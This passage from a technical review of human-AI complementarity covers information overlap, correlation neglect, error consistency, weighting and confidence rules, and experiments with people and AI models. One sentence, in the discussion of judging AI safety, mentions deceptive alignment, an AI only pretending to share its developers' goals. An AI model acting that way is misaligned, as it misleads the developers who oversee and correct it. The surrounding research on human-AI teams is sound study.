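All the amounts in Hemmer and colleagues' framework come from the accuracy of answers after the fact. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, criticise this way of scoring human-AI teams because it ignores how well anyone could have done with the information available at the time. They instead measure what a piece of information would be worth to an ideal decision-maker. This decision-maker knows how often each combination of signals occurs with each outcome, and always chooses the action with the best expected score. If R is that score, D is the set of decisions that a person has already made, and V is some further signal, then

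value of V beyond D = R(D and V together) − R(D alone)

To estimate it, a researcher trains one model to predict the truth from the person's decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions and the signal, then compares the scores of the best actions based on each model's predictions. A value near zero means the signal is irrelevant or the person has already used its information. The signal can be a fact about the case or the AI's prediction. Researchers can also reverse the roles and estimate what human decisions would add to the AI's.

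This measure gives the right result for the coin tosses. Past guesses do not help predict the next toss, so the human's guesses add nothing to the AI's, although the inherent potential is 25 errors in 100. The measure is also right for the matching bits if the researcher has access to the bits themselves. Learning the second bit adds 0.5 for someone who already knows the first, which is the entire gain.

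If the researcher has only the guesses, however, the measured value falls to zero. Guo and colleagues assume that any information people use will eventually show up as variation in their decisions. In the matching task, neither party can use its bit alone, so its guess is random and unrelated to the bit. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) relies on the same assumption when it proposes testing for private human information by adding people's decisions to the AI's inputs and checking whether the best attainable score rises. If it does, people probably know something that the inputs lack. If it doesn't, they may still hold facts that are useful only when combined with the AI's.

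Guo and colleagues tested their measure on house prices in Ames, Iowa, with 421 participants. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses from six features, then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, were labelled "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and given altered scales, so people could make little sense of them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to reduce its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But by the new measure, an ideal user could have cut the error of human estimates by 4.6 percentage points with the six-feature AI's predictions, compared with 2.0 points with the other AI's.

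People's error fell by surprisingly similar amounts with the two AIs, 6.2 percentage points with the more informative one and 6.0 with the other. These reductions can exceed the ideal user's because the ideal user starts by making the best possible use of the human estimates, correcting any consistent bias in them. The difference between the AIs was larger when the display highlighted the features that gave the AI information people had not used, with reductions of 6.9 points for the more informative AI and 5.3 for the other. An ordinary explanation, which showed how each feature had moved the AI's prediction, did no better than no explanation.

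So new information in an AI's prediction may not help much unless people can see where it is. The experiment does not show whether the teams achieved complementary performance, because Guo and colleagues measured the improvement over people working alone and not over the AI. It also does not clearly separate information from capability, because the participants had Features X and Y on their screens but lacked a way to interpret them. A measure of unused information gives the same value whether a person never received a fact or received it and could not use it.

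The researchers also applied the measure to existing data. With blood tests as the ground truth, five AI models for chest X-rays each contained information that radiologists' written reports lacked, and the reports contained information that the models lacked. In a study of deepfake videos, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the useful information available, and people's unaided judgments contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their final judgments contained about 30%, although copying the AI would have given them the same 65% as the AI.

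### When both parties have the same information

The deepfake result shows that people can receive useful information and still end up with little of it. Amin and colleagues examine one possible cause, which is that people mistake repetition for confirmation. In their model, there are many small, equally reliable clues about an unknown number. The human and the AI each average the clues they have, and some clues may be in both sets. The *overlap* is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has.

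Suppose the human and the AI have ten clues each and share six of them, an overlap of 60%. Let the expected squared error be 1 for someone who has no clues and relies on general knowledge, and let ten clues be as informative as that general knowledge. The model then implies these losses:

| How the final estimate comes about | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Human alone, or AI alone | 0.50 |
| Human treats the AI's answer as independent evidence | 0.47 |
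| Human makes the best use of the AI's answer, allowing for the overlap | 0.44 |
| Human and AI pool their 14 different clues | 0.42 |

A human who treats the AI's answer as independent counts the six shared clues twice and becomes too confident in them. Economists call this *correlation neglect*. Someone who knows about the overlap can correct the overconfidence but still cannot separate the new clues from the old ones in the AI's average. Amin and colleagues consider only a human who receives the AI's answer, but their assumptions also yield the loss for pooled clues in the bottom row. The pair could reduce their loss from 0.44 to 0.42 by exchanging their evidence as well as their conclusions.

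An ideal decision-maker in this model never does worse than the better member. With correlation neglect, the team beats both members only under certain conditions, which depend on the overlap and on how precise the AI's information is. (Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error, so twice as many clues means twice the precision.) If general knowledge is again worth as much as the human's clues, the formulas of Amin and colleagues give these ranges:

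| Overlap | The team beats both members if the AI's precision is |
|---|---|
| 0% | at any level |
| 25% | less than 2.6 times the human's |
| 60% | between 0.4 and 1.2 times the human's |
| 80% | never |

When the overlap is below 50%, the AI's answer always improves on the human alone, because most of its clues are new. Above 50%, a weak AI makes the human worse, since the harm from double counting is greater than the benefit of the few new clues. A strong AI causes a different problem. The human still improves by listening to it, but would do better to copy its answer outright than to mix in clues that it has already counted. As the overlap grows, the two limits move towards each other until no room for a successful team remains. With τ(H) for the precision of the human's clues and τ(0) for that of general knowledge, they meet at

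maximum overlap = 1/2 + τ(H) / (2 × [τ(0) + τ(H)])

which is 75% in this example.

Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mostly on the field of work rather than on the particular AI. If a better AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, the proportion that people already have stays about the same. New sensors or new types of data would change the pool and could change the overlap. They also conclude that an AI working alone must eventually beat a human who keeps neglecting correlation. But their construction allows an exception, because the AI's precision stops rising once it has used every clue it can reach. With an overlap of 25% and a reachable pool only twice the size of the human's set, the AI would never reach 2.6 times the human's precision, and the team would remain the best option.

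Amin and colleagues' model is theoretical, and they leave the measurement of overlap in real workplaces to future research. However, there is evidence for the mistake the model describes. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes findings by the economists Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz on radiologists who had an AI's predictions. The radiologists did not account for the correlation between those predictions and their own information. They also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, an error the model does not include. The economists found that unless these mistakes could be corrected, it was best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

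### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Even a person who reasons perfectly needs to know how reliable the AI is and how its errors relate to their own. Often the person doesn't know this, because the model or the task is new. Byun and Wilder (2026) ask in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* when such a person can be sure that using the AI will improve on their own predictions.

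If a person knows exactly how the AI's answers relate to the truth, any new information in those answers is enough to improve their own. If they know only that the AI's answers have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth, improvement also depends on how their errors relate to the AI's. Improvement is guaranteed when the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, because the person can then safely move a little towards the AI whenever its answer is higher or lower than their own would lead them to expect. When the two tend to make the same errors, this is safe only if the AI is known to be good enough, or the person's own answers are noisy enough, to outweigh the shared error.

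Shared clues lead to shared errors, so high overlap also makes this guarantee harder to obtain. Byun and Wilder looked for this problem by comparing two sets of human forecasts with forecasts from GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. For predictions of results from 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22. Combining the human and AI forecasts by a cautious rule did not measurably improve on the best use of the human forecasts on ForecastBench, but it improved on it by about 3% for the experiments.

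The researchers then tried to make the AI's forecasts more useful by changing its instructions, for example by asking it to correct likely human errors or to reason differently from people. Only one attempt made the correlation between the AI's errors and human errors negative. When they told the AI to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments, its squared error rose by almost a quarter, but the correlation fell to −0.34. The combined forecasts were now about 6% better than the human ones, so the AI had become more useful to the team even though it was less accurate by itself.

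## Different capabilities as a source of gains

A capability asymmetry can lead a person and an AI to err on different cases even when they have the same input. Hemmer and colleagues trace this asymmetry to how people and AI models learn. People can master a task after a few tries and draw on a lifetime of beliefs about how the world works. An AI model usually needs a huge number of examples, from which it extracts statistical relationships, but it can then process far more material than a person and detect smaller variations.

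### Equal accuracy can hide different errors

Suppose a person and an AI each classify 70 of 100 images correctly. If they fail on the same 30 images, neither can correct the other. If their errors don't overlap, at least one of them is right on every image. Their individual accuracy is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine how much they could gain by working together.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called *error consistency* to fill this gap. It starts from how often two parties would be both right or both wrong if their errors were unrelated. For parties with accuracies p₁ and p₂, this is

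expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares this figure with how often they actually are both right or both wrong:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two parties err on exactly the same cases, κ is 1. If their errors overlap only as much as chance would produce, κ is 0, and if they overlap less than that, κ is negative. Rearranging the formula gives the collaborative potential for a task with right and wrong answers:

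share both get wrong = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + κ × (1 − expected agreement) / 2

For two parties who are each right 70% of the time, the results are as follows:

| κ | Inherent potential | Collaborative potential | Perfect selection is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.33 | 14% | 16% | 84% |
| 0 | 21% | 9% | 91% |
| −0.43 | 30% | 0% | 100% |

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The average κ was 0.33 between two people, but only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual system, scored no higher with people, but its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71.

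A κ near 0 can also result from luck, as it would for guesses about coin tosses. Luck cannot explain the results here, because people shared many errors with one another that they did not share with the networks.

The same formula gives a κ of roughly 0.1 for the chest X-rays discussed earlier, 0.4 for the bowel videos and 0.5 for the breast cancers. So the physician and the program reading the X-rays made errors almost independently, while the radiologists and the AI tended to miss the same cancers.

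Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) explain how to interpret these numbers in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two parties are equally accurate, a κ of 0.33 is what would result if one copied the other's successes and failures a third of the time and was otherwise independent. They also show that the measure is noisy, with a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. When they recalculated earlier results, the difference between people and machines held up, but many reported differences between models did not.

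Accuracy also limits κ, which cannot be high when one party is much more accurate than the other and is exactly 0 when only one is perfect. A team with a perfect AI cannot do better than the AI alone, yet it has the same κ as a team of two mediocre parties with unrelated errors, which could gain a lot from collaboration. Error consistency therefore needs to be interpreted together with the two accuracies.

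### Two AIs with the same error rate

Hemmer and colleagues tested what happens when an AI makes its errors on different cases but its overall accuracy stays the same. They used photographs from 16 categories, such as airplanes, dogs and cars, and added visual noise to make them hard to recognise. The 144 participants whose results they analysed each classified 15 images. For each image, participants gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final choice. Of the 144, 76 were randomly assigned to a standard AI and 68 to a "complementary" AI trained to do well on images that people find difficult. The table gives average results as shares of the 15 images.

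| | Standard AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Error, human alone | 0.2999 | 0.2951 |
| Error, AI alone | 0.2666 | 0.2666 |
| Error, team | 0.2473 | 0.1461 |
| Inherent potential | 0.0640 | 0.2480 |
| Collaborative potential | 0.2026 | 0.0186 |
| Inherent effect | 0.0368 | 0.2196 |
| Collaborative effect | −0.0175 | −0.0990 |
| Total effect | 0.0193 | 0.1206 |

Each AI got four of the 15 images wrong. The average participant, working alone, was right on only one of the standard AI's four errors but on 3.7 of the complementary AI's. Both teams beat their AI by a statistically significant margin, but the team with the complementary AI made 41% fewer errors than the team with the standard AI. Since the two AIs were equally accurate on these images, the difference between the teams must come from which images each AI got wrong.

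If the errors of people and AI had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 8% of the images. Instead, both were wrong on 20% with the standard AI and 2% with the complementary one, which correspond to κ values of about 0.6 and −0.3 respectively. Neither value is typical, since *LAION-C* (2025), a test of vision models on distorted images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and various families of models.

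The contrast is so sharp because Hemmer and colleagues chose the images to produce it. From a test set of 240, they picked 15 on which the two AIs made the same number of errors, but on different images. On the full test set, the complementary AI was wrong 33.75% of the time and the standard AI 26.66%. The experiment is good evidence that people can make use of an AI whose errors differ greatly from their own, but it does not show that training can produce such an AI without making it less accurate.

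The experiment also provides little evidence about whether teams can find correct answers that neither party reached alone. With the complementary AI, both parties were wrong on only 0.0186 of the images, so solving all of these would have reduced a team's error by less than two percentage points. Perfect selection between the two parties' answers would have left that same error of 0.0186, far below the teams' 0.1461. Teams with the standard AI had much more to gain from new answers, but they also did worse than perfect selection.

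When the person was right and the AI was wrong, people working with the complementary AI kept their answer 89% of the time, compared with 58% for those working with the standard AI. This is probably because the complementary AI often failed on images that people found easy, where a wrong label is obvious. Hemmer and colleagues had thought that such obvious mistakes might put people off the AI's advice altogether, as earlier research on "algorithm aversion" had found.

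Participants working with the complementary AI were less good at accepting its correct answers. The figures imply that the average participant failed to accept between 1.5 and 1.8 of the 11 answers the AI had right, which explains the large negative collaborative effect. But these participants also had more opportunities to make this mistake, because only the AI was right on 28% of the images in their condition, compared with 10% in the other.

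### Training an AI to be right where people fail

Both AIs started as the same network, already trained on ordinary photographs. Hemmer and colleagues trained the standard version further on noisy images with their correct labels. For the complementary version, they also supplied a human answer for each training image, so that the network would learn to do well where people tend to fail. Hemmer and colleagues credit this approach to Madras and colleagues (2018) and Wilder and colleagues (2020).

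The idea is that an AI's mistake matters less if its human partner would have been right anyway. Suppose half of all images are easy for people, who get 90% of them right, and half are hard, with people getting 50% right. A model with limited capacity can learn to perform in one of two ways. Assuming that human and AI errors are unrelated within each half, the results are:

| | Right on easy images | Right on hard images | Right overall | Both human and AI wrong |
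|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 10.5% |
| Model B | 60% | 85% | 72.5% | 5.75% |

Ordinary training favours model A, which is more accurate. If training penalises each mistake in proportion to how often people make the same mistake, it favours model B, which nearly halves the share of images that both people and the model get wrong.

Model B is better only if people can tell which answer to believe when they disagree with the model. If they chose at random in those cases, the team would be wrong 27.5% of the time with model A and 28.75% with model B. So an AI trained this way can make a team less accurate if its users cannot recognise its mistakes. The benefit also depends on whose answers the model was trained on, since professionals may struggle with different images than the online workers who labelled the data.

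Byun and Wilder tried to use instructions to make language models complement people, largely without success, and conclude that developers will need new training methods or objectives. Hemmer and colleagues similarly advise managers to build AI that excels where human decisions fail instead of imitating human experts.

### More information or more skill?

Information and capability are hard to distinguish when a human and an AI differ in experience. If a program has learned from a million X-rays and a radiologist has seen 50,000, the program could be described as better informed or as more capable. Hemmer and colleagues describe experience in both ways. In their discussion of capabilities, they contrast people's lifelong experience with the limited set of cases in an AI's training data. Later, they list the large variety of cases in the AI's training set as information that only the AI can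 access.

If information means the input for the case at hand, the earlier cases that a person or model learned from belong to capability. They would become information if a radiologist could look up similar scans in an archive while making the diagnosis. The distinction matters in practice because a team can share a fact, but when its members differ in skill, it has to rely on the skilled member's answer or train the other one. For example, a doctor can tell a program about a patient's history in one sentence, but no one can pass on what a network has learned from a million X-rays.

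One way to tell differences in capability from differences in information is to give the person and the AI the same input and see whether they still disagree. If the disagreement disappears, it came from information; otherwise it came from capability or luck. Luck is less likely if people make the same errors as one another and the AI does not. In the house-price experiment, people without photographs had the same facts as the AI, and a large inherent potential remained. Equalising past experience would be much harder because, as *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) points out, people have no finite, controlled set of training data that researchers could match.

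Equalising the input takes more than showing people and models the same picture. In many image-recognition experiments, people see the picture for only 200 milliseconds, and at that speed the eye and the first stages of visual processing lose much of the fine detail. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) therefore blurred the pictures before showing them to a model, without retraining it. The model's κ with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between two people. A filter based directly on measurements of human vision worked about as well.

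Blurring closed 60% of the gap, so a large part of the apparent difference in processing was a difference in input. The estimate is rough because blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, and matching accuracies can by themselves raise κ. The remaining gap is more likely to reflect a true capability asymmetry.

Wolff and colleagues want models that see as people do, so they treat a higher κ as progress. A human-AI team would usually want a lower κ. The blurred model is less accurate and shares more of people's errors, so it would help a human partner less. Giving people and the AI equally detailed inputs helps to find out why they disagree, but the AI should keep the extra detail when they work as a team.

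### How the errors change as models improve

A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for a person to correct. The errors that remain may also become more or less like people's.

In vision, models' errors at first become more human-like as accuracy rises, but only up to a point. Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest κ any model could have with the people in their experiments. It peaks at 0.67 for a model that is right 67% of the time, then falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. Among the models they tested, κ also tended to be highest when accuracy was close to the human level. They argue that a model with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not. Xu and colleagues compared models at several levels of difficulty for people and found that those trained on both images and text had the most consistently human-like errors, but none came close to the agreement between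 people.

Whether language models and people appear to have complementary capabilities depends partly on whether researchers compare the kinds of errors they make or the individual cases they get wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models are inconsistent in similar ways on everyday problems, and that both sometimes handle one wording but fail on another. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that people and models make similar types of errors in similar proportions, although the order of the problems affects models less. These similarities do not rule out complementarity, because people and models may still make the same kinds of errors on different problems.

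Comparisons of individual questions show that people and models share some difficulties but not others. In a test on Dutch word puzzles, *The Shared Word* (2026) found that models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong.

The types of task that are hardest for people can be the easiest for models, and vice versa. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on short questions that most people can answer. Models did best on mathematical and rule-following tasks (98%) and worst on questions about images (83%). People did best on images (84%) and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). Across 19 narrower types of task, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. For example, people often failed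 at logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects. The researchers wrote the questions to make models fail, and the human figures cover a larger set of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable.

Opposite strengths do not guarantee a large gain. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the final set of questions correctly, so a person who corrected all of its errors would raise accuracy by only about two percentage points.

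Professional and school exams show a more one-sided difference. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. For 70% of the questions in the third that medical students found hardest, more than 90% of the models answered correctly. In the easiest third, there was no question that most models got wrong, and in three other exams such questions made up at most 1.3% of the easiest third. The models could correct many of the students' mistakes, but the students could rarely correct the models' mistakes. A one-sided difference like this leaves little inherent potential, because the AI is already the better member.

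More potential remains where both parties often fail. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared the combined judgments of two language models with the majority vote of 48 experts on 89 pitches for management research. The models were right on 63% and the experts on 42%, while always choosing the better of the two judgments would have been right on 78%. The counts give a κ of about 0.03, so the errors were almost unrelated. However, some of that potential may be due to luck.

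*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar potential gain in judging the safety of AI behaviour. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and an AI 65.3%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have added more than ten percentage points. People could correct relatively many of the AI's errors on deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals, while the AI could correct many human errors on bias and fairness.

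The same work also compared a human partner with a second AI. Errors had a correlation of 0.41 between humans and models, and 0.60 between two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have given an accuracy of about 78 to 79% for a person and a model, but only 75% for the two models. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that models agreed more with one another about which word puzzles were hard than any of them did with people. Over 92% of the models' attempts missed words that people found easy, such as "data" and "papa".

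A person can still help an AI that is more accurate overall, provided the team can identify the cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found relatively few such cases across its datasets, although in one, Hidden Agenda, human and AI errors hardly overlapped. When these cases are rare, even a small tendency to overrule the AI wrongly can cancel the gain. Suppose that, in 100 cases, only the person is right in two and only the AI is right in 20. If the team adopts both of the person's correct answers but wrongly overrules the AI in three of those 20, it gets one fewer case right than the AI would alone.

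## Correct answers neither party gave, without any interaction

When the human and the AI are both wrong, a team that can only choose between their answers will be wrong too. A correct team answer in such a case is a *new correct answer*. It can come from real collaboration, but simple arithmetic can also turn two wrong answers into a right one. Before crediting a new correct answer to an exchange between the parties, a researcher has to know what the same two answers would have produced without the exchange.

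### Selection, combination and interaction

A team can turn two independent answers into a team answer in three ways. In *selection*, the team gives one of the two answers unchanged. In *combination*, someone computes the team answer from the two answers, or from the confidence each party stated, without any contact between the parties. In *interaction*, at least one party's reasoning or information changes because of the other, as when a radiologist looks again at a region the program marked.

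Selection can overlap with combination and interaction, because selection describes the team's final answer, while the other two describe how the team reached it. "Take the more confident party's answer" is a combination that always ends in a selection, and a discussion may end in one too. The Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* describes psychologists' work on the same problem in pairs of people, where they ask whether the benefit of working together is purely statistical or partly due to social interaction.

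### Two estimates on opposite sides of the truth

Suppose a house is worth $500,000. The human estimates $440,000 and the AI estimates $580,000, so they are off by $60,000 and $80,000. The average of the two estimates is $510,000, which is off by only $10,000, and neither party has learned anything from the other. If the AI is more accurate than the human on average over all cases, the formulas of Hemmer and colleagues divide the $70,000 reduction from the AI's error on this house into an inherent effect of $20,000 and a collaborative effect of $50,000.

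The average does well here because the two estimates *bracket* the truth, one too low and the other too high, so their errors partly cancel. If both were too high, the average would lie between them and could not beat the closer one. Even with bracketing, the average beats both estimates only if the larger error is less than three times the smaller. With the human at $440,000, the average stops improving on the human's estimate once the AI's estimate reaches $680,000, because the average is then $560,000, which is just as far from the truth.

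The two estimates don't have to count equally. Ferrario derives the fixed weight for the human's estimate that gives the lowest squared error over a set of cases:

weight = sum of (human − AI) × (truth − AI) / sum of (human − AI)²

If the result is below 0, the best weight is 0, and if it is above 1, the best weight is 1. The human's estimate should therefore get some weight if, overall, it differs from the AI's in the direction of the truth. For the single house above, the weight is 0.57, which gives exactly $500,000. No single weight can fit every house, but a researcher can estimate the best overall weight from past sales and apply it to new ones.

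Over many cases, the benefit of averaging depends on how the two parties' errors are correlated. Suppose both parties have an average error of $60,000, and their errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. If the errors are unrelated, averaging reduces the error to about $42,000, while perfect selection, which always picks the closer of the two estimates, reduces it to about $35,000. If the correlation is −0.5, averaging gives $30,000 and perfect selection $38,000. The two methods perform equally at a correlation of −0.28, and averaging is more accurate below that.

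Negative correlations are unusual, but Byun and Wilder's contrarian forecasts reached −0.34. So even when a team exceeds perfect selection on numerical estimates, this does not prove that its members interacted.

### A diagnosis that both parties ranked second

New correct answers can also come from combination when the answer is a category. Suppose a patient has one of three diseases, and the human and the AI state how likely they consider each:

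| Disease | Human | AI | Average | Multiplied and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 27.5% | 10% |
| B | 45% | 45% | 45% | 80% |
| C | 5% | 50% | 27.5% | 10% |

The human's diagnosis is A and the AI's is C. Each assigns B nearly as high a probability as its own diagnosis and assigns the other's diagnosis a low one, so B has the highest average probability. If the patient has B, averaging has produced a correct answer that neither party gave. A researcher who recorded only "A" and "C" as their individual answers might conclude that they had worked out B together.

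Multiplying the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% also gives B, with much more confidence. This is the right calculation if the parties used separate evidence and the three diseases were equally likely beforehand. If they relied on the same evidence, it counts that evidence twice.

Whether averaging improves on both parties here depends on the loss. If only the named diagnosis matters, the loss falls from 1 for each party to 0. Cross-entropy loss doesn't change, because it depends only on the probability given to the true answer, B, which stays at 45%. Ferrario proves that under cross-entropy, no rule that keeps each probability between the two parties' values can beat the better party on any single case. Multiplying is not subject to this limit, because it raises B from 45% to 80%. But a rule that moves probabilities outside the parties' range can also become confident in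 a wrong answer, and in Ferrario's simulations a few such errors could outweigh many small gains.

On yes-or-no questions, averaging cannot overturn an answer that both parties consider more likely than not, but other ways of combining their judgments can. In Amin and colleagues' rare-disease example, neither the doctor's flag nor the AI's was enough to justify treatment, but the two together were.

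### Combining labels and confidence

People rarely state a probability for every option, so a practical rule needs to work with less information. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a rule that combines a person's label for an image and their confidence rating (low, medium or high) with an image-recognition network's scores for every possible label. The researchers applied four levels of distortion to 1,200 photographs, producing 4,800 images in 16 categories. Each of 145 people classified 200 of the images, and five networks classified all of them. The people and the networks never received each other's answers.

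The researchers fitted the rule on some of the images, estimating how far to trust each kind of answer, and tested it on the others. The table shows how often the combined answer was right, averaged over the five networks.

| What the rule used | Least distorted images | Most distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| The two labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and the network's scores | 92.5% | 70.7% |
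| All of these, and typical errors for each category | 93.3% | 74.8% |

On the most distorted images, knowing each party's confidence and which categories it tended to confuse added 11 percentage points to what the labels alone could give, without any contact between the parties.

Steyvers and colleagues also used a stricter test of complementarity than most studies. A person paired with a network had to outperform both two people and two networks. The same kind of rule combined the answers in each pair. This test excludes gains that any second opinion would have brought. Many person-network pairs passed, but only when the person and the network were about equally accurate. A person paired with AlexNet, the weakest network, did not always beat two people.

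Mixed pairs did well because their errors were less alike. The researchers estimated a correlation of about 0.4 between the underlying confidence of a person and a network, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. Their theory shows what this is worth. Let the *signal* be how far the true label's score typically stands above the others, relative to the noise. For two equally able parties whose scores have correlation ρ, the formula reduces to

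combined signal = single signal × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

A second party strengthens the signal by about 20% at a correlation of 0.4, by about 8% at 0.7, and not at all at 1.

These accuracy figures do not separate images on which the rule chose the person's or the model's label from images on which it produced a third. A rule of this kind can do both, even when the person states no confidence. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers) uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often people give each label to each kind of image, to combine a person's label with a model's probabilities.

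Suppose a model gives 50% to "bear", 40% to "dog" and 10% to "cat", and a person answers "cat". On past images under the same conditions, people answered "cat" for 90% of cats, 40% of dogs and 5% of bears. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these rates gives 0.025 for bear, 0.16 for dog and 0.09 for cat. The combined answer is therefore "dog", although the model's answer was "bear" and the person's was "cat".

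### Gains across cases and within a case

Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, offer a way to describe how much each party contributes. They treat the team answer as a weighted average. If w is the human's weight in a case, the AI's is 1 − w. A team that sends each case to one party uses only weights of 0 and 1, and a team that mixes the two answers uses weights in between. Two measures summarise the pattern:

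across-case complementarity = variance of w over the cases

within-case complementarity = 1 − average of (w − (1 − w))²

Their examples use four equally likely cases:

| Human's weight in the four cases | Across cases | Within a case |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0.84 |

Despite their names, the measures describe how much weight each party's estimate gets, not how much accuracy improves. Averaging two estimates that are both too high gives the maximum within-case complementarity of 1, even though the average is less accurate than the closer estimate. The within-case measure plus four times the other measure always equals 4m(1 − m), where m is the human's average weight. For a fixed m, one measure can therefore rise only when the other falls.

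Rastogi and colleagues computed the best weights for combining human and AI predictions in a simulation where the target depended on ten features. The human and the AI, both represented by simple linear models, shared some features and split the rest equally. The best team answers mixed the two predictions more when the human and the AI had no features in common. As the overlap grew, the best policy moved towards picking one prediction in each case. This happens because, if the weight can differ from case to case, the best mixture equals the true value only when the two predictions bracket it, meaning they lie on either side of it. Otherwise, the best mixture is just the closer prediction. Parties with the same information tend to err in the same direction, so their predictions bracket the truth less often.

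The paper associates within-case complementarity with collaboration based on communication, and associates deferral with sending each case to one party. But two predictions can be mixed without communication. In the house example, the weight is one half and the within-case score is the highest possible, even though the two parties never interacted. The weights cannot represent an answer outside the range of the two predictions, such as a price corrected for a leaking roof that only one party knew about. Reaching that answer requires either an exchange between the parties or a rule that does more than average their predictions.

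### When the more confident person decides

Experiments with pairs of people show how a simple rule can imitate the benefit of talking. In *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), two people looked for a faint visual target and discussed their answers when they disagreed. When the partners had similar ability, the pair did better than its better member, and the researchers attributed this to the partners telling each other how confident they were.

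Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, repeated the task without the conversation. In each of 256 trials, students at the University of Haifa saw two brief displays of six striped patches, said which display contained a patch with higher contrast, and rated their confidence from 50 to 100%. Koriat then matched 38 of them by accuracy into 19 "virtual" pairs, adjusted the ratings because some people are always more confident than others, and took the more confident member's answer on each trial. The virtual pairs were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better members alone, and 18 of the 19 pairs were more accurate than their better member.

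The same rule worked for general knowledge. When students judged which of two European countries had the larger area, the rule was 81.4% accurate, compared with 78.4% for the better member. When they judged which had the larger population, it was 82.0% accurate, compared with 79.7%.

The gain is small compared with what perfect selection would have achieved. Koriat's counts imply that the members of a pair disagreed on about 39% of the visual trials, and that the more confident member was right on about 56% of those. Always choosing the correct member when they disagreed would have given about 87% accuracy across all the visual trials. Since there were only two options, one member was always right when they disagreed, so on those trials neither the rule nor a real pair could have found a new correct answer. The experiment therefore bears on the related claim that a pair must have interacted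 if it beat its better member.

Koriat did not compare the size of the gain with that of real pairs on the same trials. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, did so with 29 pairs of men. Both members answered privately and marked their confidence. If they disagreed, one of them decided for the pair. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how reliably he could detect small differences in contrast, and divided the weaker member's by the stronger member's:

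| Weaker member's sensitivity as a share of the stronger's | Confidence rule against the better member | Real pair against the confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Rule does better | About equal |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Rule does better | Real pair does better |
| Below 0.6 | Rule does worse | Real pair does better |

For people of nearly equal ability, the rule matched what real pairs achieved. When abilities differed more, real pairs did better than the rule, because the member whose confidence was the better guide to his accuracy tended to get his way. Discussion made no detectable difference. The 14 pairs who could see only each other's answers and confidence performed about as well as the 15 who could also talk, but with so few pairs, a small benefit of discussion could have gone unnoticed.

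Taking the more confident answer is a weak comparison for human-AI pairs, because a human and an AI often differ in ability. A rule that learns from past cases how reliable each party is, like that of Steyvers and colleagues, is a fairer comparison because it can use some of the knowledge that gave the real pairs their advantage.

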